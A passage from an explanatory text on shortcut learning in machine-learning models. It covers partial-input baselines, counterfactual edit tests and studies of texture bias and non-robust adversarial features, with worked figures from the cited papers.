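| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20% | 43.9% / 65.5% | 49.2% / 65.9% | 37.9% / 77.8% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 25% | 47.9% / 76.0% | 49.6% / 68.0% | 44.6% / 81.0% |

All nine scores without images are well above chance, even on MMMU-Pro, whose designers had already removed questions that text-only models could answer. Asadi and colleagues state that in every pairing of model and benchmark, the score without images exceeded the extra points that images added. Their counts do not bear this out for Gemini 3 Pro, which gained 36.7 points from the images on MicroVQA after scoring 32.1% without them. (The counts may come from a separate run.)

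The researchers then removed every question that at least one of the three models had answered correctly without the image, which eliminated 77% of MicroVQA. That figure overstates how much of the benchmark a model can solve without the image, because if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of the questions.

The researchers also followed the older procedure of training a model without the evidence. They trained a small text-only language model, with three billion parameters, on 100,000 chest X-ray questions from a benchmark called ReXVQA, leaving out the X-rays. On held-out questions it outscored all the leading multimodal models they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones, so a reader could reasonably imagine a radiologist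 examining the X-ray, although the model had never received an image.

The choice of baseline matters most when one answer is much more common than the others. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. A medical language model that received only the question scored 55.3%, higher than two of the five multimodal models that also received the X-ray. But always answering "No" would have scored 52.0%, so the model got little from the wording. It scored 91.8% on the 452 questions taken from a collection in which every finding was present, where always answering "Yes" would have scored 100%. The model scored well there because it answered "Yes" to nearly every question.

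Some benchmarks are harder to solve without the images. On *MedRealMM* (2026), a test built from Chinese online medical consultations, leading models scored between 23.2 and 35.1 from the text alone, and 14 to 20 points higher when they also had the patients' images.

### What a high score shows

A high partial-input score shows that the remaining part of the input is enough to predict many of the labels. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out that although the cue exists, a model given the whole input may not use it. Such a model also has the proper evidence, which the partial-input baseline lacked.

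Gururangan and colleagues also divided the SNLI test set into easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and hard ones, which it had not. The best full-input model scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers inferred that such models rely heavily on artifacts, but the gap could also arise because the hard examples are more difficult for other reasons. A model that made the same decisions as the hypothesis-only classifier would score 0% on the hard examples, so the full-input model was evidently using something else much of the time.

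A model can answer many questions about X-rays without seeing them and still use the X-rays when it has them. Without any image, Qwen3-VL-32B still gave 64.3% of the answers it had got right with one. But when Lotfinia and colleagues substituted another patient's X-ray for which the correct answer was the opposite, the model changed 48.4% of its correct answers, so it did use the image. Only edits like this, which change one thing in the input, can settle whether a given model uses a cue.

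A high score is still useful for judging a human reconstruction. It shows that a model can get the right answer without comparing the sentences or looking at the image, so a right answer alone doesn't prove that the model did either.

### What a low score does not show

Feng and colleagues built two datasets to show that a baseline can fail while a trivial shortcut remains. For the first, they copied each SNLI hypothesis three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the label ("Entailment", "Neutral" or "Contradiction"). A hypothesis-only model receives three identical inputs with three different labels, so it can do no better than chance, but a model given both parts can read the answer from the premise.

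A premise-only baseline would expose that trick, so the second dataset hides the label from both. Each premise contains one of the code words A, C and E, and each hypothesis one of B, D and F. The pair determines the label:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in premise** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **C in premise** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
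| **E in premise** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each label appears once in every row and column, so a single code word carries no information about the label. If the data consist only of these nine pairs, both partial-input baselines get one in three right, while a model given both words can score 100% without understanding any language.

Real data contain milder versions. Feng and colleagues trained a stronger hypothesis-only model, which scored 70.1% on SNLI. When they also gave it the last noun of the premise, its score rose to 74.6%, so it solved 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. In one, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the noun was "camera". A person would see no contradiction there, but in similar training examples children had been smiling at cameras.

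A baseline can also fail to reveal a shortcut because the tester did not train it. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a text-only model two sets of multiple-choice questions about images or videos. It scored about 25% on both, roughly what guessing would give. They then trained it on four fifths of each set at a time and tested it on the remaining fifth. Its score rose by 5.4 points on MMStar and by 13.6 on the other set, which was part of VSI-Bench, a benchmark of spatial questions. (Scores are the average probability the model gave to the right option.) The wording of the prompt can also hide a shortcut. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it did worse in most categories than when they did not mention the missing image.

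And a test that removes the whole image cannot detect a shortcut inside the image, such as a mark left by a particular scanner.

### Why training picks up shortcuts

Training adjusts a model to reduce its *loss*, a number that measures how badly its outputs fit the labels. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Take a simple classifier that adds up one weight per word for each of the three inference labels. If all its weights start at zero, it gives every label a probability of 1/3, and the first step of training changes the weight linking word w to label l in proportion to

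n(w) · [p(l | w) − 1/3]

where n(w) is the number of training hypotheses that contain the word. Like the wolf classifier's formula, this one takes no account of whether a person would accept the cue as evidence. With the counts from Poliak and colleagues, "sleeping" gets a push of 108 × (0.88 − 0.33), or about 59, towards contradiction, and "Nobody" gets about 35. The less reliable word gets the larger push because it is more common.

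For each code word in the second artificial dataset, p(l | w) is exactly 1/3, so the push is zero and this classifier can never learn the code. A neural network can use the code only after it forms a feature for the pair of words. The proper evidence starts at the same disadvantage because it also depends on a relation, in this case between the premise and the hypothesis. By the time a network starts to represent that relation, it may already be using "Nobody" to answer confidently and correctly. The loss on those examples is then close to zero, so they only weakly push the network to learn the comparison.

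Researchers call the tendency to learn simple patterns first *simplicity bias*, and Geirhos and colleagues discussed its effects in 2020 as *shortcut learning*. The calculation above shows one way the bias can arise, but deep networks are much more complicated, and a pretrained language model does not start from zero.

Brown and colleagues measured how much a model can learn from patterns in the questions and answers alone. They trained LLaVA-Video-7B, a model that answers questions about videos, on 10,000 questions built from the same templates as VSI-Bench but about different scenes. The answers to such questions follow patterns. In VSI-Bench, for example, over half of the counting questions have the answer "2". After training, the model's score on VSI-Bench rose from 36.7 to 57.1 with the video and from 25.9 to 44.7 without it. The gain was 20.4 points with the video and 18.8 without it,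 so most of the apparent improvement in spatial understanding did not require the video.

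## Testing whether the model relies on a cue you can name

A partial-input baseline can show that the data contain a cue, but not whether a model uses it. An observer can test this by making a *counterfactual edit*, which changes only that cue in an input, such as the snow behind a husky. She then checks whether the output changes.

### Counting changed outputs

The observer collects inputs that contain the cue and records the model's output for each. She then edits the cue in every input and counts how many outputs change. The edit should leave the correct answer as it was, because otherwise a model that does the task properly will change its output too. (Lotfinia and colleagues' X-ray swaps changed it on purpose, to see whether the models used the image.)

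Some outputs would change after almost any edit. The observer therefore also makes a *control edit* to the original inputs, which changes about as much of the input but leaves the cue alone. The net effect of the cue is the number of outputs that changed when the cue was edited minus the number that changed after the control edit.

Suppose that a model sorts customer complaints into urgent and routine. A person would go by what went wrong, but the observer suspects that the model goes by exclamation marks. She takes 200 complaints that contain them and replaces them with full stops, and 60 outputs change. Then she restores the exclamation marks and changes an equal number of other punctuation marks, and 12 outputs change. The net effect is

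(60 − 12) / 200 = 0.24

or 24 percentage points. With 200 texts, the margin of error is six to eight points either way, depending on how many texts changed after both edits. She should also check the direction of the changes. If the model treats exclamation marks as a sign of urgency, most of the 60 should have gone from urgent to routine.

The 24 points may leave out complaints where exclamation marks contributed but other evidence was strong enough to keep the label the same. If the model gives probabilities, the observer can detect these smaller contributions by measuring how far the probability of "urgent" falls.

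### Inputs on which two cues disagree

The observer can also write inputs on which the suspected cue and the cue a person would use point to different answers, then check which answer the model gives. She can write these inputs because she can name the suspected cue, whereas the observer in the earlier two-cue example could not pick them out.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested whether natural language inference models assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. The assumption is correct for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". It fails if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains the same words. A person would notice who paid whom. But in the training set, MNLI, 2,158 examples supported the assumption and only 261 contradicted it. About half of those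 261 had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could handle them with a second shortcut and keep the first.

Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs built from 30 types of template. The overlap rule gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. Some hypotheses rearrange words from the premise, some repeat a run of adjacent words ("The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced"), and some repeat a whole clause ("If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept"). The best of the four MNLI-trained models they tested, a language model called BERT, scored 84% on MNLI's own test. On HANS, it was right on 95% to 99% of the pairs where the rule works. Where the rule fails, it was right on 16% of the pairs with rearranged words, 4% of those with repeated adjacent words and 16% of those with a repeated clause, although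 guessing would give 50%.

BERT scores about 55% on HANS overall, which looks like guessing, but separating the examples where the word-overlap rule works from those where it fails shows that BERT answered "entailment" almost every time. The crowd workers whose answers McCoy and colleagues kept averaged 76%, and three linguists averaged 97%. The crowd workers did about as well where the rule works (75%) as where it fails (77%), so word overlap probably did not cause their mistakes.

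The rule does not describe BERT perfectly either. BERT never recognised that "The senators mentioned the artist" fails to entail "The artist mentioned the senators", but it was right 39% of the time on another type of rearrangement, involving "and". After about 30,000 similar examples were added to its training data, BERT answered virtually all of HANS correctly, so the network could learn the distinction. In another experiment, the added examples included passive sentences that don't entail the hypothesis but none that do. BERT then misclassified every passive sentence that does entail the hypothesis, probably because it had learned that a passive premise means no entailment.

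### Shape against texture

Many researchers used to think that a convolutional neural network (CNN), which scans an image with small filters, combined edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and then combined the parts into a car. This closely resembles the explanation we might give by imagining how a person recognizes a car. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested it in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They first removed texture by turning photographs into black silhouettes. The networks did much worse than people, but their training had included no silhouettes, so unfamiliarity could have been the cause.

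The researchers therefore made images with texture that conflicted with their shape. A program redrew one photograph in the texture of another, producing, for example, a cat with an elephant's skin. Ten people and four networks assigned 1,280 of these images to 16 categories. The instructions told people that there was no right or wrong answer. The researchers then calculated

shape share = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

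which leaves out every answer that matched neither category. The share was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. To a person the cat was still a cat, while ResNet-50's top answer was "Indian elephant". When the researchers trained a ResNet-50 on photographs redrawn in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, its shape share rose to 81%.

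For several years this was the standard account of how such networks differ from people. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute it in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the borrowed textures also carried colours and pieces of outline, and that the program had spread the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture category filled more of the picture. People had also answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have nudged them towards shape. The researchers also object to the forced choice, because the cue a network follows when two conflict may just be the more conspicuous one, rather than the one it depends on in ordinary photographs.

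They weakened one cue at a time, instead of putting cues in conflict, and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. A 6 × 6 grid disrupted local shape, the form of an object's parts. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. Twenty people saw 800 pictures for a fifth of a second each and chose from written category names. Each person saw only one version of a picture. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

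| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP (trained on images and captions) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy with smoothed textures but only 28% after the finer shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. Modern training reduces the reliance on local shape in some networks, but EfficientNet still depends on it heavily.

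The comparison between 80% and 28% is less decisive than it looks, because the two edits differ in strength. The researchers found that a nearly identical filter left about half of the texture, while the finer shuffle left only 18% of the shape. They acknowledge that suppression reduces a cue without eliminating it.

The two studies also use "texture" differently. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture filled with small bottles as bottle texture, but it contains plenty of local shape by the later study's definition. Both studies found that an ordinary ResNet-50 depends on small-scale detail much more than people do, so an observer who assumes it sees objects as she does is still wrong. The later study changes which detail she should suspect and how widely the finding applies. CLIP's results were close to people's on all four edits. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour,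 and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture.

The first column also shows that people, surprisingly, kept 97% of their accuracy when the picture was in nine shuffled pieces, so they evidently did not need an intact outline. Imagining how a human would decide relies on an assumption about how people decide, and that assumption can also be wrong.

### Sentence patterns and subject areas

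Language models trained on much more text than BERT can learn similar shortcuts. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied whether these models link a sentence's grammatical pattern to its subject area. The researchers found that a model could answer "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which follows the same pattern but means nothing. A person who saw only the first answer would assume that the model understood the question.

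To test this under controlled conditions, they further trained OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on 21,606 facts from Wikipedia. Each type of fact, such as a place's country or a book's genre, had its own sentence pattern. They then edited the sentences and measured how often the model completed the fact correctly, both in the pattern it had learned for that type and in a pattern from another subject area. The table shows the results for the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters.

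| Wording | Pattern from the same area | Pattern from another area |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 0.84 | 0.50 |

If the model had only memorised which names go together, it would have done equally well in both columns. If it had relied on meaning, the antonyms should have lowered its accuracy, but they made almost no difference as long as the pattern was familiar. The row for random words complicates the researchers' account, because those sentences keep the grammatical pattern and yet accuracy fell to 0.13. The pattern alone was not enough, and the model seems to have relied on it together with recognisable wording.

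Because the researchers put this correlation into the training data themselves, the experiment shows that a model can learn it, but not how often models do. They also tested existing models for it, using instruction templates from FlanV2, a public training collection. When the models judged the sentiment of short texts with synonym edits, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy fell from 0.85 with "in-domain" templates to 0.48 with "cross-domain" ones, and GPT-4o's fell from 0.69 to 0.36. Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.33 with both.

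These drops are weaker evidence than they appear. For each text, Shaib and colleagues called a template in-domain if the model had already answered correctly with it, and cross-domain if it had not. A model will usually do worse on reworded versions of prompts it got wrong than of prompts it got right, whether or not it links grammar to subject area. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama-4 results speculative because they could not confirm that either model was trained on FlanV2. They did not test models that reason before answering.

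### Misleading objects in pictures

An observer might instead start from a model's mistakes and look for the cues behind them. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* with vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They collected 11,225 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o had got wrong, then used GPT-4o to flag errors that might come from a spurious correlation. It flagged 1,717, and human reviewers accepted 194 of them. In one type of error, a person holds an umbrella in sunshine and the model answers that it is raining.

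For each accepted case, the researchers generated ten pictures with the suspected cue and ten without it, keeping the question and correct answer the same. They kept a case if at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points more accurate without the cue. This left 124 spurious patterns, and they tested 15 models on them. The models scored between 15% and 38% on the original pictures, below the 41% expected from random guessing. They scored between 23% and 51% on the generated pictures with the cue, and between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources.

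Scores below chance suggest that the models tend to choose the same wrong answers, but GPT-4o had already failed all the original questions, so some may be hard or mislabelled. The generated pictures provide better evidence, but a gap of 30 points between two sets of ten pictures is only three answers. If three models each had a 50% chance of answering any picture correctly, with or without the cue, at least one would show a gap that large in the expected direction about 35% of the time. Since 64% of the accepted cases passed, many of the patterns are probably real, but some of the 124 may be due to chance. The lower scores also don't measure the effect of the cues precisely, because the ordinary questions differ from the others in more than the presence of a cue.

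Most of these cues are easy to see and name. A model might label someone walking with ski poles as skiing. An observer might have the same first thought but reject it after looking at the person's feet, and she would then misjudge the model's decision by assuming that it used that evidence too. Prompting GPT-4o to describe possible misleading features before answering raised its score on the original pictures from 16% to 42%, which is still about chance.

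### Letting a program propose the cues

In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a language model proposes cues as rules that a computer can run, such as whether the hypothesis contains the word "never". *UNMASK* keeps a rule if it is associated with the same label in two separate parts of the data. To test whether a classifier uses a cue, it has GPT-4o rewrite texts to remove the cue with as few changes as possible. It then runs the rule again to check that the cue is gone, and uses a second language model to check that the correct answer is still the same. It counts a cue as used if removing it reliably lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than a small threshold.

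They tried this on BERT and on RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, both trained on the same MNLI examples. The program found ten cues, including several versions of word overlap. The edits showed that BERT relied on nine of them but RoBERTa on only six. One cue paired "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. In the data, the odds of its associated label were ten times as high with the cue as without it (an odds ratio of 10). Neither model relied on it, so anyone who inferred reliance from the data alone would have been wrong about both.

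On two collections of film reviews, the edits confirmed none of the 13 cues tested, although these cues also predicted the labels well. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because words such as "wonderful" express the sentiment that the classifier is supposed to detect. Presumably the edited reviews expressed the same sentiment in other words, and the classifier still recognised it.

The procedure compares each edited text with its original but does not subtract the effect of a control edit, so some of the drop for BERT could come from the rewriting itself. Rewriting the film reviews lowered the probabilities by less than one percentage point on average, which is partly reassuring. But that was a different task, and a control edit on the MNLI sentences would have been better.

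### How edits can mislead

An edit can produce an input unlike anything the model has seen. Shuffling an image's tiles creates straight edges where none existed, and a network may respond to those edges as well as to the loss of shape. A control edit should copy this side effect, for instance by drawing the same grid over an intact picture. Training can also prepare a network for one kind of damage but not another. Burgert and colleagues note that some of the modern networks they tested may have trained on images with patches missing, which could have made them better at handling shuffled images.

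Edits to text often change several cues at once. Removing "not" from a sentence usually reverses its meaning, so an editor who must preserve the correct answer has to rewrite the rest, which may change the sentence's length and its overlap with the premise. By default, UNMASK removes all the confirmed cues in a text together and attributes the whole drop to each one. On a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, this method confirmed all ten cues for BERT, but only nine were confirmed when the editor removed one cue and kept the others.

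Some edits also change the correct answer by accident. In an audit of 100 edits that UNMASK had accepted, 94 preserved it. At that rate, a model that makes no mistakes would change about 6% of its outputs. In the customer complaints example, that could account for six of the 24 points, and changing other punctuation marks would not reveal this.

An edit can also miss a cue that the model uses. If urgent complaints usually contain both exclamation marks and words in all capitals, either may be enough for the model to label a complaint urgent. Removing only one would then leave the label unchanged, so an observer who tests them separately could wrongly conclude that the model uses neither. She should remove both at once before ruling them out.

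All these tests begin with a cue that a person or a language model has put into words. Ravuru and Srivastava's program cannot find a shortcut based on topic or writing style, because no simple rule expresses it. They also ran the search on a dataset of preferred and rejected chatbot answers. For the category that tested whether answers followed precise instructions, the program proposed 95 cues, and none passed the statistical checks. The category may have no shortcuts, or it may have some that the program could not write as a rule.

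## Testing for predictive patterns that people cannot see

An observer can replace snow with grass because she can see the snow, but she cannot edit a pattern too faint to notice. Before 2019, she would also have had little reason to look for one. Researchers knew that adversarial perturbations could change a network's answer, but they tended to attribute this to accidents rather than to predictive patterns.

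Some researchers attributed the effect of perturbations to geometry. A network treats a picture as a point in a space with one dimension for each colour value, so the space has thousands of dimensions even for a small picture. For certain kinds of data, researchers had shown that any boundary between two classes in such a space runs close to a large share of the points, so a tiny step in the right direction carries those points across it. Others attributed the effect to overfitting, in which a network fits chance details of its training pictures and its boundaries end up in odd places. If these were the only causes, perturbations would reveal little about how a network classifies unaltered pictures, and the observer's reconstruction of those decisions could still be right.

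Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that many perturbations work by altering patterns that predict the label on ordinary pictures. A network trained for accuracy would learn such patterns simply because they are useful. A human reconstruction could then leave out a cue even when nobody is attacking the network. (They also noted that researchers can train fairly robust networks on standard collections of pictures, which the geometrical account does not fully explain.)

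### Useful, robust and non-robust features

To define their terms, Ilyas and colleagues consider two classes, with the label y equal to +1 for one class and −1 for the other. They shift and scale each feature f so that its value f(x) for a picture x averages 0 over the data and has a variance of 1. A feature is *ρ-useful*, for some ρ above zero, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over the data. A useful feature thus tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. Now suppose that an attacker may add any perturbation δ from an allowed set Δ and chooses the most damaging one for each picture. The feature is *γ-robustly useful*, for some γ above zero, if

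E[inf y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

where inf is the lowest value the attacker can reach. A *useful non-robust feature* is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but an attacker can push its average below zero, so that it points to the wrong class.

In the earlier two-cue example, the visible cue was right 90% of the time and the hidden cue 95%. Suppose that the two classes are equally common, that the visible cue is measured as +1 or −1, and that the hidden cue is measured as +0.01 or −0.01. The hidden measurement is multiplied by 100 to give a feature with a variance of 1. The attacker may change each measurement by up to 0.02. Goh (2019) showed in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* that, when a feature is a weighted sum of pixel values, its usefulness under attack is its ordinary usefulness minus the product of the allowed perturbation size and the feature's sensitivity to the perturbation.

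| | Visible cue | Hidden cue |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 |
| Penalty | 1 × 0.02 = 0.02 | 100 × 0.02 = 2 |
| Usefulness under attack | 0.78 | −1.10 |

Ordinary training does not use the bottom row. With the simplest loss that Ilyas and colleagues consider, training pushes each feature's weight by an amount equal to the feature's usefulness, so the hidden cue's weight gets the larger push. If the weights end up at 0.90 for the hidden cue and 0.80 for the other, the network follows the hidden cue whenever the two conflict. A picture from the +1 class with both cues right scores 0.80 + 0.90 = 1.70. After the attacker lowers both measurements by 0.02, it scores 0.80 × 0.98 − 0.90, or about −0.12, and the predicted label flips.

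Whether a feature counts as non-robust depends on what the attacker may do. If the attacker's limit were 0.005, the hidden cue would keep a usefulness of 0.40 and count as robust. The definition also doesn't refer to people, so a non-robust feature could still be visible to them.

Goh found that the definition of a useful non-robust feature is too broad in another way. Suppose a third measurement is either +0.01 or −0.01 at random. Multiplying it by 100, adding it to the visible cue, and rescaling the sum to a variance of 1 gives a feature with a usefulness of 0.57, which falls to −0.86 under attack. This feature counts as useful and non-robust, even though all of its usefulness comes from the visible cue.

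Goh also tried to construct the kind of feature that Ilyas and colleagues meant, using simple linear patterns from photographs of trucks and frogs. No single pattern stood out as both useful and non-robust, but summing many fragile, nearly useless ones produced a feature that was both. Such a cue has no location in the picture, so an observer could not point to it as she can to snow.

### Training on labels that look wrong

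To find out whether real pictures contain useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which little else could teach a network the correct labels. They started with a standard network, meaning one trained in the usual way for accuracy. For each training picture x, they chose a target class t and searched for a slightly altered picture that the network would classify as t:

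x_adv = the picture x′, within a distance ε of x, that gives the lowest loss L(x′, t)

The researchers replaced the altered picture's original label with t. After doing this for the whole training set, they trained a new network on the relabelled pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

One of the two collections was CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten classes such as cats, frogs and ships. The limit ε on the total change to a picture was 0.5, where each colour value runs from 0 to 1 and the total is the square root of the summed squares of the changes. Spread evenly over a picture's 3,072 values, that is about 0.009 each, or roughly two of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. The altered pictures look almost identical to the originals, so a person looking through the new training set finds a cat labelled "ship" or a frog labelled "truck"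 and concludes that the labels have been mixed up.

The researchers chose the targets in two ways. In the random version, they drew each picture's target at random from all the classes. In the deterministic version, they used the class that came after the picture's own in the list. For example, if "deer" came after "cat", every cat was labelled "deer".

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
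|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Relabelled, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Relabelled, deterministic targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 scores 10%. The new network would have scored about the same if the perturbations had exploited only accidents of the original network, because learning those accidents would not help it classify ordinary photographs.

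The 64.4% accuracy on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the classes in a larger collection into nine, is harder to interpret. Of the 203 original classes it draws on, 118 are kinds of dog, so always answering "dog" would score about 58% if each original class is equally common in the test. The relabelled training sets do not train a network to answer that way, because the random targets are spread evenly over the nine classes and the deterministic version gives dogs some other label. The result is therefore better evidence than its distance from 58% suggests, although it depends heavily on how accurately the network classifies dogs.

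Other researchers have obtained similar results. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with deterministic ones. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) used random targets on five collections of medical images, including CT scans and tissue slides, and the new networks beat chance on all five. For the tissue slides, accuracy averaged over classes was 59.24%, against 11% for guessing. A specialist would have seen the training slides as ordinary tissue with the wrong labels. But these images were only 32 pixels on each side, and Mouton and colleagues have not confirmed the result at the resolutions that doctors use.

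### Why the deterministic targets are stronger evidence

Even when the target labels are random, a network could learn from features that people can see. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) explains this with cats and dogs. Suppose a plainly visible feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can move it by 0.1. The feature is robust, because a change of 0.1 cannot turn a cat into a dog. With random labels of +1 and −1, the average of label times feature is zero before the attack. The attacker then moves the feature by 0.1 towards the new label in every picture, which raises the average to 0.1. A network could learn the visible feature from this small correlation and use it to classify the test photographs correctly. Its success would then not be evidence of predictive patterns that people cannot see.

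With deterministic targets, every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog "cat". The average of label times visible feature is −1 before the attack and −0.9 after it, so the feature is still strongly associated with the wrong label. A person who learned from these pictures would call cats "dogs" and dogs "cats", and would get nearly every test photograph wrong. A network that learned the same rule would do equally badly, so one that scores well must have learned something else.

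This argument also rules out Goh's mixture of a visible cue and random flicker. The attack would reverse the flicker but leave the visible cue paired with the wrong label, so a network that relied on the mixture would fail the test.

To check which rule their CIFAR-10 network had learned, Ilyas and colleagues scored its answers against both the correct and the shifted labels. It gave the correct label for 43.7% of the test photographs and the shifted label for 16.2%. Both the visible and the hidden features predicted the training labels, but the network followed the hidden ones more than twice as often.

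As a control, they built the same training sets with an adversarially trained network, which had learned from perturbed pictures and so depended less on non-robust features. Small perturbations rarely change such a network's answer, so they add little that a new network could learn. With deterministic targets, the new network gave the correct label for only 5.8% of photographs and the shifted label for 65.5%, which means it had learned the rule a person would learn. With random targets, it still gave the correct label for 25.2%, which suggests that the loophole is real and may account for some of the 63.3%.

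### Removing the hidden patterns

If non-robust features make a network vulnerable, removing them from the training pictures should make an ordinarily trained network harder to fool. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with a companion dataset they call "robustified".

They again used an adversarially trained network. A network's last layer computes its answer from a list of numbers, which Ilyas and colleagues treat as the features that the network uses. For each training picture x, they took another picture at random and altered it until its list of numbers nearly matched that of x:

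x_r = the picture that makes the difference between g(x_r) and g(x) as small as possible

where g turns a picture into its list. They kept x's label for the result. Features that the adversarially trained network uses now go with the label as they did before. Any other feature should keep roughly the value it had in the random starting picture, which has no connection with the label.

They then trained a network on these pictures in the ordinary way. They also built a control set by the same procedure, using a standard network instead of the adversarially trained one. The table shows accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test photographs, both unaltered and under attacks of two sizes.

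| Training | Untouched | Attack of 0.25 | Attack of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, robustified pictures | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, control pictures | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Changing only the pictures raised accuracy under the weaker attack from about 4% to 48%, so the vulnerability comes partly from the data. The new network is still much easier to fool than the adversarially trained one. Crawford and colleagues have since found non-robust features in robustified pictures that they made themselves.

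The control pictures mostly resembled their random starting pictures, so their labels looked wrong to a person. The network trained on them still classified 87.68% of the untouched photographs correctly, slightly more than the network trained on the robustified pictures.

### Why one perturbation can fool several networks

A perturbation made for one network often fools others with a different architecture (arrangement of layers and connections). A possible explanation is that the perturbation alters a pattern that predicts the label, which any network trained on similar data may have learned. The transfer would be harder to explain if the perturbation exploited a quirk of the first network.

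Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on the deterministic relabelled pictures made for ResNet-50 and measuring how well each classified untouched photographs. They separately trained the same architectures on ordinary pictures and counted how often perturbations made for ResNet-50 fooled them. The perturbations more often fooled the architectures that had learned more from the relabelled pictures. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, although five architectures are a small sample and a general similarity to ResNet-50 could produce both results.

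If several independently built classifiers all label an image "wolf", their agreement is weak evidence that they are using the muzzle and ears, because they may have learned the same invisible pattern from similar photographs. In the experiments by Dujmović and colleagues, networks agreed with one another about images on which people disagreed with the networks.

### Whether an explanation can be meaningful and faithful

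Ilyas and colleagues conclude that, as long as models rely on non-robust features, we cannot expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. They also warn that methods for making explanations look more sensible may hide features the model relies on. Mouton and colleagues show what such a method might hide by comparing two networks' saliency maps for a CT scan of a right kidney. The ordinary network's map looked almost like noise and changed markedly after a small perturbation, while the adversarially trained network's map stayed stable and concentrated on the relevant anatomy. Smoothing the noisy map might make it easier to read, but it would not make the ordinary network rely more on the kidney.

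The conclusion follows only if useful non-robust features exist, people cannot make sense of them, a faithful explanation has to include them, and ordinary models rely on them.

The relabelling experiments are strong evidence that predictive patterns that people cannot see exist, at least for networks trained to predict labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how useful these patterns are beyond that setting. Engstrom and colleagues accept that some perturbations exploit faults rather than features.

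People may be able to make sense of some non-robust features, because the definition depends on whether an attacker can reverse a feature's effect with a small change, not on whether people can recognise the feature. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesises that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, an explanation that mentioned whiskers would be meaningful and partly faithful. It would still mislead anyone who took it to mean that the network responds to whiskers as people do, since a change too small for people to notice can reverse the network's response.

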